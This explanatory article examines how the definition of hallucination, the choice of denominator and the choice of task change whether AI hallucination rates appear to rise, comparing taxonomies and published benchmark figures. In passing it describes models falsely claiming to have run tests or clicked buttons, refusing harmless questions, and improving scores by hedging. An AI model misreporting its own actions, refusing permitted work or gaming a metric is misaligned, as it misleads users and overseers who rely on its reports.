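# How the definition of hallucination changes whether AI hallucination rates appear to be rising

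## Where the claim of rising hallucination rates comes from

In the spring of 2025, New Scientist and The New York Times both reported that the newest AI models hallucinated more often than the models they replaced. The term "hallucination" covers several kinds of error in AI output, the best known being a false statement presented as fact. The reports described a reversal, because AI companies had been making such errors rarer for more than two years.

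Language models are programs that produce text by calculating which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of writing. This calculation doesn't check whether a sentence is true. The most likely continuation is usually correct when the training text mentions a fact many times, but it may be an invented name or date when the fact rarely appears. A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained further to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, does this with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the model learns to try different strategies and recognize its mistakes.

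On 16 April 2025 OpenAI (2025) published a system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks, for two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, a test that asks questions about people, o3 had a hallucination rate of 33%, compared with 16% for the company's earlier reasoning model o1. TechCrunch was the first outlet to report this, according to Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*, and many others followed. In *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) doubted that a change on this one internal test was interesting enough for "dozens of headlines". As far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of PersonQA.

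Metz and Weise (2025) made a broader claim in their May New York Times article, *A.I. Hallucinations Are Getting Worse*. In the version syndicated in The Star as *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025), they wrote that reasoning systems from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese startup DeepSeek were producing more errors, and that the cause was not entirely clear. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that hallucinations are not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models.

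Both publications relied on two kinds of test. In one, a model answers questions about people using only what it learned in training. In the other, the model summarizes a document, and the tester looks for material in the summary that the document does not support. Vectara, a startup that makes AI tools for businesses, has run a summarization test on news articles since late 2023. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had a hallucination rate of 14.3% on that test at a time when OpenAI and Google had brought other models down to 1% or 2%. New Scientist's definition of hallucination, however, was broader than either test's. It also covered answers that are true but irrelevant to the question, and failures to follow instructions.

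Press articles from 2026 differ on whether hallucination is rising. *AI Hallucinations Are Getting Worse as Models Scale* (Okeke, March 2026) supported the claim with PersonQA figures for o3 and o4-mini that were by then eleven months old. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) starts from the premise that AI tools "might be hallucinating less" and focuses on the remaining errors, which sound convincing and are therefore hard to catch. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and chief technology officer of an AI company, told Axios that a fall in hallucinations gives him no comfort, and compared the problem to an iceberg that is mostly under water.

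### What goes into a hallucination rate

PersonQA is a benchmark, a set of tasks that researchers give to different models to compare their scores. A grader, which can be a person, a model or a program, decides whether each output counts as an error. Developers often use another language model as the grader because there are thousands of answers to mark. A hallucination rate depends on the rule for what counts as an error, the denominator and the choice of tasks, so changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

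Academic references show most clearly how much the rule matters, because a cited work either exists or does not. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. They first searched for each cited title in an index they had built from two scholarly databases, and found no match for 4.9% of the references. Many of these were harmless, because the reference pointed to a non-academic source or the software had misread the title. Excluding references that were unlikely to be academic lowered the unmatched share to 2.33%, and extracting the titles more accurately lowered it to 1.54%. The team then looked up the references that were still unmatched in Google Scholar.

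Some references were still untraceable after the cleaning steps, but papers contained such references long before chatbots existed. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the level before the end of 2022 as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucination. They also looked only for titles that do not exist, so they would miss a real title with the wrong authors. Stopping after the first search would have given a "fake reference" rate more than three times the rate after the cleaning steps, from the same papers.

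The choice of denominator can even reverse a comparison. Suppose an older model and its successor are each asked 100 questions. The older model attempts 60 and gets 15 wrong, while the successor attempts 95 and gets 20 wrong. Errors have risen from 15% to 20% of all questions asked (the wrong-answer share) but fallen from 25% to 21% of questions attempted (the error rate on attempts). Both calculations are correct, so a headline writer who has only one of them could report that the newer model is worse or that it is better.

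Real models can also rank differently depending on how the rate is calculated. When programmers ask a language model for code, the response sometimes includes an instruction to install a software package that does not exist. This is a factual fabrication, a false statement about the world presented as true. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measures how often this happens in five models, using nearly 40,000 responses from each. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of the five as a share of all packages mentioned (5.02%) but the lowest as a share of all responses (2.15%), mainly because it refuses 31.51% of the requests. A refusal mentions no packages, so it doesn't affect the first rate, but it lowers the second because it counts as a response without an error.

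Reported hallucination rates also depend on the task. The Times article alone gives o3 rates of 6.8% for news summaries, 33% for questions about people (PersonQA) and 51% for general factual questions. OpenAI describes the two question sets as evaluations "that aim to elicit hallucinations", so the PersonQA rate is not an estimate of how often o3 misleads people who use it for other tasks, such as getting help with an email.

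### Counts that rise while rates fall

Much of the evidence that people meet outside the laboratory is a count of errors without a count of uses. The legal analyst Damien Charlotin keeps a catalogue of legal decisions that involve inaccurate AI-generated content, and Fortune (2026) reported that it held 1,459 of them by May 2026. About a year earlier, before he began the catalogue, such cases had surfaced two or three times a month. By May 2026 they were surfacing around five times a day, an increase of at least fiftyfold. The increase does not show whether lawyers' software had become less reliable, because the catalogue does not record how many filings lawyers drafted with AI and got right.

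Zhao and colleagues estimate that 146,932 hallucinated citations entered four large collections of scientific papers in 2025, projecting from data through August. The estimated share of references that were hallucinated also rose, and by August 2025 it ranged from 0.21% in bioRxiv, a biology collection, to 1.91% in SSRN, a repository for social science and law. But this share is calculated from all references, including those that researchers found themselves, so it rises when more researchers use a model to find references, even if the model is no more error-prone than before. The steepest increase began in mid-2024, about eighteen months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants that generate citations automatically.

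There is evidence that some newer models fabricate citations less often than older ones did. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) revisited a 2023 experiment in which Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, these models rarely fabricated a citation, though they note that some models still do. The newest models they tested came out a year after the paper audit ends, so the two results cover different periods. The results are compatible in any case. If the share of fakes among a model's citations falls from 20% to 5% while people ask for ten times as many citations, the number of fakes still rises to 2.5 times what it was.

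The number of non-existent references in posted papers also depends on screening, so stricter moderation would lower the count even if the models did not change. Moderators at arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and computer science, reject a disproportionate share of the manuscripts with non-existent references, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of these references still get through.

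Sometimes the hallucination rate rises along with the count. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, tracks fabricated legal citations across successive GPT models. Early versions of GPT-4o had a much lower rate than GPT-3.5, but the improvement did not continue. GPT-5.1 has a rate of 6.57%, a statistically significant increase. Newer models also put more citations in each document and cite less familiar cases, which take longer to verify. A clerk checking a brief may therefore find more false citations than before, even if the share of citations that are false has not changed.

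### The claim as an argument

The headlines of 2025 are about rates, and the reasoning behind them is short enough to write out:

1. Newer models score worse than their predecessors on hallucination tests.
2. Those tests measure the same thing from one generation of models to the next.
3. What the tests measure is what readers mean by "hallucination".

Therefore hallucination is rising.

The claim that hallucination rates are rising depends on all of these premises. If any of them is false, the test scores do not show whether hallucination is rising or falling.

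The claim that newer models score worse is a general one, but its support in 2025 came from a handful of reasoning models. It would be false if most other new models did better than their predecessors, or if the same models did better on other tests. The result also depends on which older model is used for comparison. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly on PersonQA because small models have less knowledge of the world, so comparing its 48% rate with that of the larger o1 partly measures the difference in size. The models that count as "newer" also keep changing, and findings about one set may not hold for the next. When Queen and Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 later ones, most either no longer held or had weakened substantially within 15 months of publication.

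The same test can measure something different from one generation of models to the next. This happens if someone replaces the questions or the grader, but it can also happen because the models change. OpenAI cautions that its comparison values for models already in service, including o1, come from the latest versions and may differ slightly from those it published at launch. A change in how readily a model answers has a larger effect. When a model answers questions that its predecessor declined, abstentions become a mixture of right and wrong answers. OpenAI reported something similar with o3, which "tends to make more claims overall" and so made more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. In Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), an interviewee named Sanders defended reasoning models against the Times article on similar grounds. He said such a model guesses repeatedly until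 it has a satisfactory answer, and will hallucinate more because "it's going to take more swings at the plate". To the extent that this is right, a worse score reflects a greater readiness to answer, which casts doubt on the premise that the test measures one constant thing.

The premise about what readers mean depends on the definition of hallucination, which experts disagree on. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines it as a model confidently giving an answer that is not true. Under that definition, a true remark that a model adds to a summary is not a hallucination, although a tester who compares the summary only with its source would mark it as one. The definition also excludes accurate answers to the wrong question, which New Scientist counts as hallucinations.

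The examples in the Times article are different kinds of error. A support bot at Cursor, a company that makes a tool for programmers, told customers that they could no longer use the product on more than one computer. There was no such policy, so the bot made a false statement about the world. A chatbot asked for a good marathon on the West Coast suggests a race in Philadelphia, which doesn't answer the request even if the race is a good one. Another chatbot gives the number of households in Illinois and cites a source that may not contain it. That number could be correct, in which case the fault would be in the citation. PersonQA, which supplied the most quoted number of that spring, consists of questions about people and would not detect the marathon error or the unsupported citation.

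## How taxonomies of hallucination divide the errors

Sorting the errors in the Times article requires a taxonomy, and researchers have published many since 2020. The taxonomies differ mainly in whether an output has to match a document, the facts, the user's instructions or the model's training data. An answer can match one of these and conflict with another, so one study may count it as a hallucination and another as correct.

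### Departures from a source text

The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination comes from research on automatic summarization. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) treated a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the source document. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document. For example, one model summarizing an article about a London mayoral race described the likely candidate Sadiq Khan as a former mayor. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the document, as when another model gave the politician Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel.

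Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations are both unfaithful to a supplied text, whether or not they are true. Intrinsic ones contradict the text, and extrinsic ones go beyond it. In one example, a model dated an election to 2016, which was correct but not in the article it was summarizing. Maynez and colleagues counted this as an extrinsic hallucination, and also as a "factual hallucination" because the added fact was true. They argued that such additions are acceptable if they improve the summary. FaithBench, a later test of summaries, has a separate "benign" label for them, and "benign addition" is a useful name for the category.

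In a 2020 study, the distinction between unsupported and false content made little practical difference. Annotators checked 2,500 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, 2,000 written by four AI systems and 500 by journalists. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones, which add information missing from the article, were false. But the system pretrained on a large body of general text added true information more often than the others. As models learn more about the world, a rule that counts every addition as a hallucination will count more true statements. It would also count many additions by human writers, since the journalists' summaries often included facts missing from the articles.

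*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) applied the two terms to other tasks, such as translation and dialogue, and changed their meaning slightly. It defines a hallucination as intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it cannot be verified from the source. The description of Khan as a former mayor, which the article did not confirm, would therefore change from intrinsic to extrinsic if nothing in the article contradicts it.

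Ji and colleagues define faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination, so if a model reveals someone's real phone number from its training data, they count it as a hallucination because the number is not in the source. They report that, for questions without a source document, researchers mostly treat world knowledge as the source and study "intrinsic" errors. An invented birth date would therefore be extrinsic in a summary if the source document gave no birth date, but intrinsic in an answer to such a question.

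### Facts and instructions

Chatbots often answer without a source document, and the meaning of "hallucination" shifted as they spread. According to *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023), recent work on language models used the word only for false or unverifiable statements, because true information that goes beyond a source can be helpful and isn't necessarily an error.

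Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, kept both meanings and named them factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or makes a claim that nobody can verify. Their examples include a response that credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone, and one that blames the building of the Eiffel Tower for the extinction of a "Parisian tiger" that never existed. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instruction, the supplied context or the response's own logic.

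Huang and colleagues use "faithfulness" much more broadly than summarization research did. When a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital is Paris, they count the reply as a faithfulness hallucination. The reply is true, but it is an off-task answer, meaning one that does not address the request or breaks an instruction. They also count an algebra mistake in which a model correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

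The detection system HAD uses a more detailed version of this scheme. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, define 11 categories, seven under faithfulness and four under factuality:

- **Instructions:** the output performs a different type of task, or misses a requirement such as format, length, subject or tone.
- **Supplied text:** the output contradicts the text, adds unsupported information where the task forbids it, or omits something it should include.
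- **Internal consistency:** the output contradicts itself or has an incoherent structure.
- **Factuality:** the output gets a single fact wrong, combines or interprets facts wrongly, invents an entity, or invents claims about a real one.

Several of these categories have little to do with invention. One example is a recipe that lists a quarter cup of milk twice. In another, a user asks the model to correct the spelling of "The dog barked loudley at it's foe", and the model returns "The dog barked loudly." Xu and colleagues classify the omission of the last three words as a hallucination, although the remaining sentence makes no false claim.

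Error counts under a detailed taxonomy also depend on how well the grader recognizes each category. Xu and colleagues tested their detector on 1,124 flawed outputs and an equal number of sound ones. They made the flawed outputs by having GPT-4o insert errors into correct ones, then checked and edited the results by hand. The best version of the detector separated flawed from sound outputs with 89.10% accuracy. It correctly labelled 85.79% of the outputs with incoherent structure, but only 31.82% of those with a single wrong fact and 16.67% of those with wrongly combined facts. It often passed the factual errors as sound, mainly because it lacked the background knowledge to recognize them. A comparison of categories based on this detector would therefore undercount factual fabrications relative to structural faults.

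### Any unacceptable answer

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, offer formal definitions that cover more errors still. For a query *q*, let *F(q)* be the set of acceptable responses. The model's response, LLM*(q)*, is a hallucination whenever

LLM*(q)* ∉ *F(q)*.

They divide these responses into three main types:

- A **factual hallucination** contains at least one statement outside *D*, the set of all true statements about the real world.
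- A **faithfulness hallucination** fails to satisfy at least one of the instructions in the query, whether explicit or implied.
- A **logical inconsistency** contains two propositions that contradict each other.

Li and colleagues define faithfulness as following the user's instructions. If a user asks when Joe Biden took office as president and whom he defeated, a response that gives the correct date but leaves out the opponent is a faithfulness hallucination, though a milder one than a response that addresses neither part. A summary that adds a true detail from outside the article breaks no instruction unless the tester assumes the request means "use only this article".

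The survey also counts some true statements as hallucinations. In a "procedural hallucination", everything the model writes is correct, but nothing in its training data supports it, so the model is right by luck. The argument for counting these cases is that a model that guesses correctly may guess wrongly the next time. Testers can rarely apply the category because they would have to search the training data for support.

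The general definition's more basic weakness is that it makes "hallucination" almost a synonym for "unacceptable answer". Li and colleagues acknowledge that, because it compares strings of text, it would count even a correct answer as a hallucination if the wording were unexpected. It also counts a refusal as a hallucination, unless the tester has included refusals among the acceptable responses.

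### Consistency with the training data

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates hallucination from factual error. It defines hallucination as a conflict with information the model had access to, and factuality as correctness about the world. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the training data.

Bang and colleagues give examples about the Summer Olympics. In one, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 writes that the most recent Games took place in Tokyo in 2021. By December 2024 this answer is out of date, but they don't count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In another, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but counts as an intrinsic hallucination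 because it contradicts the document.

One argument for separating the two problems is that they need different remedies. A model can prevent hallucination by abstaining, either declining to answer or saying it does not know, but this adds no knowledge. Access to current sources can correct an outdated answer. Bang and colleagues also point out that the truth is sometimes controversial, whereas a model's training data is fixed.

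Under the definition in HalluLens, a model may repeat a falsehood without hallucinating, because Bang and colleagues exempt anything that some part of the training data supports. Huang and colleagues use the common claim that Edison invented the light bulb as an example of a hallucination that a model learns from its data. HalluLens would class the same claim as a factual error but not a hallucination. Its definition is also hard for outside researchers to apply, because developers seldom publish their training data. HalluLens uses Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it, and adds questions about things that do not exist, such as a fictitious Hong Kong bookstore.

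Some evidence suggests that the categories reflect real differences between errors. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty, which developers use to flag likely hallucinations. The tests covered unfaithfulness to supplied texts and three HalluLens tasks, using three small models from 2023. Uncertainty was often only weakly linked to errors, and the strength of the link varied widely with the task and the model. A method that detects one kind of error may therefore be of little use for another.

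### How one sentence changes category

By 2025 "extrinsic" had at least four meanings. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a news article reports that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready that year, and a model's summary adds that China has already started clinical trials. Suppose the addition is true and the model learned it in training.

Maynez and colleagues and Ji and colleagues would both call this an extrinsic hallucination, because the article does not mention China. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) reserves "extrinsic" for additions that no accessible knowledge source can verify, so a tester who finds a report of the trials would not count it as extrinsic. Under the HalluLens definitions, the sentence is intrinsic, because Bang and colleagues extend that term to content that the input does not support. They would not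 call it extrinsic, because it agrees with the training data.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) defines "extrinsic" as inconsistent with the training data or with reality. The added sentence conflicts with neither, so it is not extrinsic under this definition. The outdated Olympics answer conflicts with reality, so it is extrinsic for Cossio, although Bang and colleagues would not count it as a hallucination. Anyone comparing "extrinsic hallucination rates" from two papers needs to check which definition each one uses.

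The word "factual" causes a similar problem. In 2020, "factual hallucination" meant an addition that was true, but Li and colleagues use it to mean a false statement.

### A broad category and a single definition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term "confabulation" instead of "hallucination" in its Generative AI Profile of July 2024. The category covers false content that a system presents confidently, as well as output that diverges from the prompt or other input, or that contradicts the system's earlier statements. This breadth suits a risk category, because organizations that use AI want to know about all of these failures, but it makes the category a poor basis for a single rate.

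Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) try to replace the competing schemes with one template in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. They start with a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who studies how models answer general questions might call it correct.

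Their solution is to make the tester state three things. The reference world *W* is whatever counts as the truth, such as a document, a database or the state of a web page. The view *V* is the part of that world the model can see. The conflict policy *P* settles which source wins when two disagree. The tester then breaks the output into separate claims and marks each as true, false or unknown. An output *y*, produced in response to an input *x*, hallucinates if and only if it contains at least one false claim:

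there is a claim *c* in *y* such that *T*(*x*, *c*) = false,

where *T* is the function that assigns the marks under *W* and *P*. If the passage about Holmes overrides everything else, the model's reply is a hallucination. If the real world does, the reply is correct.

The definition excludes bad plans and missed instructions as long as the model makes no false claim about the world. It includes false accounts of what the model did. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) hallucinates if it claims to have clicked a button that does not exist.

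Liu and colleagues describe their template as covering the earlier definitions, but it does not quite reproduce the oldest one. Maynez and colleagues counted every unsupported addition as a hallucination. The template counts only false claims, and labels a claim "unknown" if the reference can neither confirm nor refute it. A tester could recover the earlier rule by treating everything outside the document as false, but two testers who choose differently will still report different rates. Liu and colleagues accept this. They want testers to make such choices explicit and do not expect the template to settle them.

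The template also admits errors that many people would call poor reasoning. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a benchmark built partly from small simulated worlds in which every fact is known. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.4% of questions about what it could directly observe, but on 25.3% of questions about causes and effects, such as what a fire, a flood or a pressure plate would do. Its overall hallucination rate in these worlds was 5.0%. Liu and colleagues conclude that an overall rate mixes different failures.

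### Eight hard cases

The table applies seven definitions to eight cases. Where a paper does not discuss a case, the entry follows the wording of its definition. "Unclear" means the wording supports either answer.

| Case | Maynez and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues (HAD) | Li and colleagues | Bang and colleagues (HalluLens) | NIST | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
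| A date of birth that the model invents when answering from memory | Out of scope | Yes, factuality | Yes, factuality | Yes, factual | Yes, extrinsic | Yes | Yes |
| A true detail added to a summary | Yes, extrinsic | Unclear | Yes, faithfulness | Only if it breaks an instruction | Yes, intrinsic | Unclear | Not if its status is "unknown" |
| A faithful summary that repeats a false claim from its source | No | Yes, factuality | Only if the task requires factual accuracy | Yes, factual | No | Yes | Depends on the reference |
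| A true answer to another question | Out of scope | Yes, faithfulness | Yes, faithfulness | Yes, faithfulness | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Correct content in the wrong format | No | Yes, faithfulness | Yes, faithfulness | Yes, faithfulness | Unclear | Yes | No |
| "I ran the tests" when the model ran none | Out of scope | Yes, factuality | Unclear | Yes, factual | Only if it conflicts with the input | Yes | Yes |
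| An outdated fact | Out of scope | Yes, factuality | Yes, factuality | Yes, factual | No | Yes | Yes, if the reference is current |
| A refusal to answer a harmless question | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, unless refusals are acceptable | No | Unclear | No |

The invented date of birth is the only case that counts as a hallucination under every definition that applies to it. It is also the kind of error most people think of when they hear the word.

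Taxonomies disagree most about summaries that add a true detail missing from the source. Huang and colleagues come close to addressing this case when they discuss a summary that describes a "Dr. Kim" as South Korean although the article gives no nationality. They call this a hallucination, but they don't say whether it would still be one if Dr. Kim really were from South Korea.

When a source document is wrong, definitions that check a model's output against the facts can give a different result from those that check it against the source. A model that accurately summarizes a mistaken article has done what the user asked. A tester who checks the summary against the facts would still find a false statement, at least if the summary states the error as fact rather than attributing it to the article.

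HAD counts outdated facts as hallucinations, and gives the example of a model that still places the footballer Lionel Messi at Barcelona. HalluLens would not count that answer if the model's training data ended before he left. Giving a model web search could therefore lower its hallucination rate under HAD by removing such answers, but their removal would not change its rate under HalluLens.

Refusals can lower the hallucination rate under one definition and raise it under another. Suppose a new model declines ten harmless questions that its predecessor answered, five correctly and five with made-up information. Under HalluLens, the new model has five fewer hallucinations because refusals don't count as hallucinations. Under the formal definition of Li and colleagues, it has five more if the tester's set of acceptable responses contains no refusals, because all ten refusals then count.

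Counting missed instructions as hallucinations can also reverse a trend. Suppose 12 of an older model's 100 answers contain a false statement and another 10 are true but ignore the requested format. For its successor, the figures are 14 and 3. The hallucination rate rises from 12% to 14% under the definition of Liu and colleagues, which excludes missed instructions, but falls from 22% to 17% under HAD, which includes them.

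Some definitions also require that the error be stated confidently, whatever type of error it is. OpenAI and NIST both include this condition, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes hallucination as stating incorrect "facts" with high confidence. Under such a definition, a false date preceded by "I'm not certain" may not count. A model could then improve its score by hedging more, without knowing any more than before. That would be real progress if it hedged mainly when it was wrong, because readers would know which answers to check.

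### The dispute over the word

Some researchers object to the word "hallucination" itself. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told New Scientist in 2025 that the word suggests errors are aberrations in an otherwise grounded and trustworthy system. She also said it makes machines seem human, because to hallucinate is to perceive something that is not there, and language models do not perceive anything.

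Her first objection fits the way these models work. The same calculation of likely words produces both true and false sentences, so a false sentence is not a sign that the program has malfunctioned. Developers can still reduce how often the calculation gives a false result.

The second objection concerns a comparison that researchers made deliberately. Ji and colleagues explain that a hallucination in psychology is an unreal perception that feels real, and that hallucinated text likewise seems fluent and grounded when it is not. This comparison describes the effect on the reader and does not require the machine to perceive anything. Computer vision researchers also used the word favorably, to mean filling in plausible detail in an image.

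In the same article, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, said that models also make mistakes by relying on unreliable sources or outdated information, which he treats as problems beyond hallucination. On this view, a model that faithfully repeats an unreliable web page has not hallucinated, so a model with a falling hallucination rate can still give many wrong answers. HalluLens similarly separates outdated facts from hallucinations, whereas HAD and the scheme of Huang and colleagues count them as hallucinations.

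The main argument for keeping the word "hallucination" is practical. Liu and colleagues consider it too entrenched for a ban to be realistic. Dropping it would also make new results harder to connect with years of earlier tests that use it in their titles and scores.

A new word would not settle what to count either. NIST's definition of "confabulation" matches the hallucination scheme of Huang and colleagues in all eight cases in the table. The term also comes from psychiatry, where it means a false memory that the person believes, so it invites much the same comparison with human minds.

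## Short factual questions answered from memory

Short factual questions ought to give the cleanest comparison between generations of models, because an invented answer, such as a made-up date of birth, counts as a hallucination under every definition that covers answers from memory. The tester asks for a single fact, the model answers without a document or a search engine, and the grader compares the answer with the known one. A wrong answer is a factual fabrication. Each response makes only one claim, so the problems of counting hallucinations in long answers hardly arise.

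Published hallucination rates are hard to compare, because a model that lacks the fact can guess or abstain, and testers treat abstentions differently. On one prominent test, the hallucination rate rose between two OpenAI models while the share of questions answered wrongly fell by a quarter.

### The questions and the grading

SimpleQA consists of about 4,000 short-answer questions on many subjects, while PersonQA covers only people. For its April 2025 system card, OpenAI ran both tests on o1, o3 and o4-mini and reported each model's accuracy (how often it answered correctly) and hallucination rate. The card does not list abstentions separately, so readers have to infer them by subtracting both numbers from 100%.

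The company Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, runs a harder test called AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An AI agent drafted the questions from authoritative publications, then reworded or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It also discarded a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation, because the question tested knowledge of one source rather than of the subject.

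The team also tested the questions on models from many developers and used the results to keep the set difficult. At launch, only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, largely because the questions were chosen to be hard.

Each model is instructed to answer only if it is confident, since abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. "Not attempted" applies only to responses that contain no answer, such as a statement that the model isn't certain of the value. A guess that opens with "I'm not sure" still counts as an attempt.

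### Three denominators

Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the partially correct ones, *i* the incorrect ones and *a* the abstentions. There are three common ways to turn *i* into a rate:

- wrong-answer share = *i* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- error rate on attempts = *i* / (*c* + *p* + *i*)
- wrong share of non-correct responses = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of non-correct responses that are wrong. OpenAI's published rates look like wrong-answer shares. OpenAI doesn't report partially correct answers for either test, so *p* drops out, and a reader can calculate the other two rates from the system card. The last three columns below were calculated this way.

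| Test and model | Correct | Wrong-answer share | Neither | Error rate on attempts | Wrong share of non-correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% | 30% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% | 80% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% | 75% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% | 83% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% | 100% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% | 99% |

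All three rates rise from o1 to o3 on PersonQA, but by very different amounts. The wrong-answer share doubles, the error rate on attempts rises by about two fifths, and the wrong share of non-correct responses rises from under a third to four fifths. The choice of rate can also change how the models rank. On PersonQA, o4-mini gives many more wrong answers than o3, but its wrong share of non-correct responses is lower because it abstains on more of the questions it can't answer.

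These derivations assume that both of OpenAI's figures are shares of all questions, which is uncertain because the system card describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. If both figures were shares of attempts, they would add up to 100% for every model, but o1's PersonQA figures add up to only 63%. Accuracy could still be a share of all questions and the hallucination rate a share of attempts. In that case, o1 answered about 9% of the PersonQA questions wrongly and o3 about 29%, and all three rates would still rise.

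The table also helps quantify OpenAI's remark that o3 makes more claims, both right and wrong. Out of every 100 PersonQA questions, o3 attempts 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. It would have exactly these totals if it did as well as o1 on the 63 questions o1 attempted, then answered another 29 that o1 declined and got 12 of them right. So o3 may be no less accurate than o1 on the questions o1 attempted. Confirming this would require results for individual questions, and OpenAI itself called for more research into the cause. Whether reasoning training made o3 more likely to attempt an answer is a separate question.

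The change is much smaller on SimpleQA. The share of wrong answers rises from 44% for o1 to 51% for its successor, and OpenAI calls the effect minor. One likely reason is that o1 already attempted about 91% of these questions, so its successor had little room to guess more.

### A trend that the denominator reverses

From o1 to o3 the denominator affected only the size of the change. AA-Omniscience has a case in which it also decides the direction.

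In the November 2025 paper, GPT-5 at its "high" reasoning setting answered 39% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate, the share of its non-correct responses that were wrong answers, was 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly (81% of the remaining 61%). A later edition of the results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, shows GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" setting with 57% correct and a net score of 20. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of the questions wrongly, which is about 86% of its non-correct responses.

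| Model on AA-Omniscience v1 | Correct | Wrong-answer share | Partial or no answer | Error rate on attempts | Wrong share of non-correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | about 49% | about 12% | about 56% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | about 37% | about 6% | about 39% | about 86% |

The error rates on attempts leave out partially correct answers, because the published figures don't separate these from abstentions. Counting them as attempts would lower both rates slightly.

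GPT-5.5 would give about 12 fewer false answers than the other model to the same 100 questions, but it has the higher hallucination rate as the test defines it. Rounding in the published figures can't explain the higher rate, which is about 83% even with the rounding most favorable to GPT-5.5. The comparison is imperfect because the two models ran at different reasoning settings. The results may also come from different graders, since Artificial Analysis replaced its grading model in the first half of 2026.

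The two measures can disagree because each leaves out a different kind of response. The wrong share of non-correct responses leaves out correct answers, so, with partial answers set aside, it depends only on the ratio of wrong answers to abstentions. GPT-5 gave about four wrong answers for every question it left without a full answer, and GPT-5.5 gave about six. Wrong answers fell, but abstentions fell proportionally more, so this rate rose. The error rate on attempts leaves out abstentions and depends only on the ratio of wrong answers to right ones.

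By this measure, a model's hallucination rate can rise when it learns a new fact and makes no new mistakes. A model with 60 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 10 abstentions has a wrong share of non-correct responses of 30 out of 40, or 75%. If it learns the answer to one of the ten questions it declined, the rate becomes 30 out of 39, or 77%. Artificial Analysis also uses the rate in its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. In this example, the rise in the hallucination rate almost exactly cancels the effect of the higher accuracy on the index.

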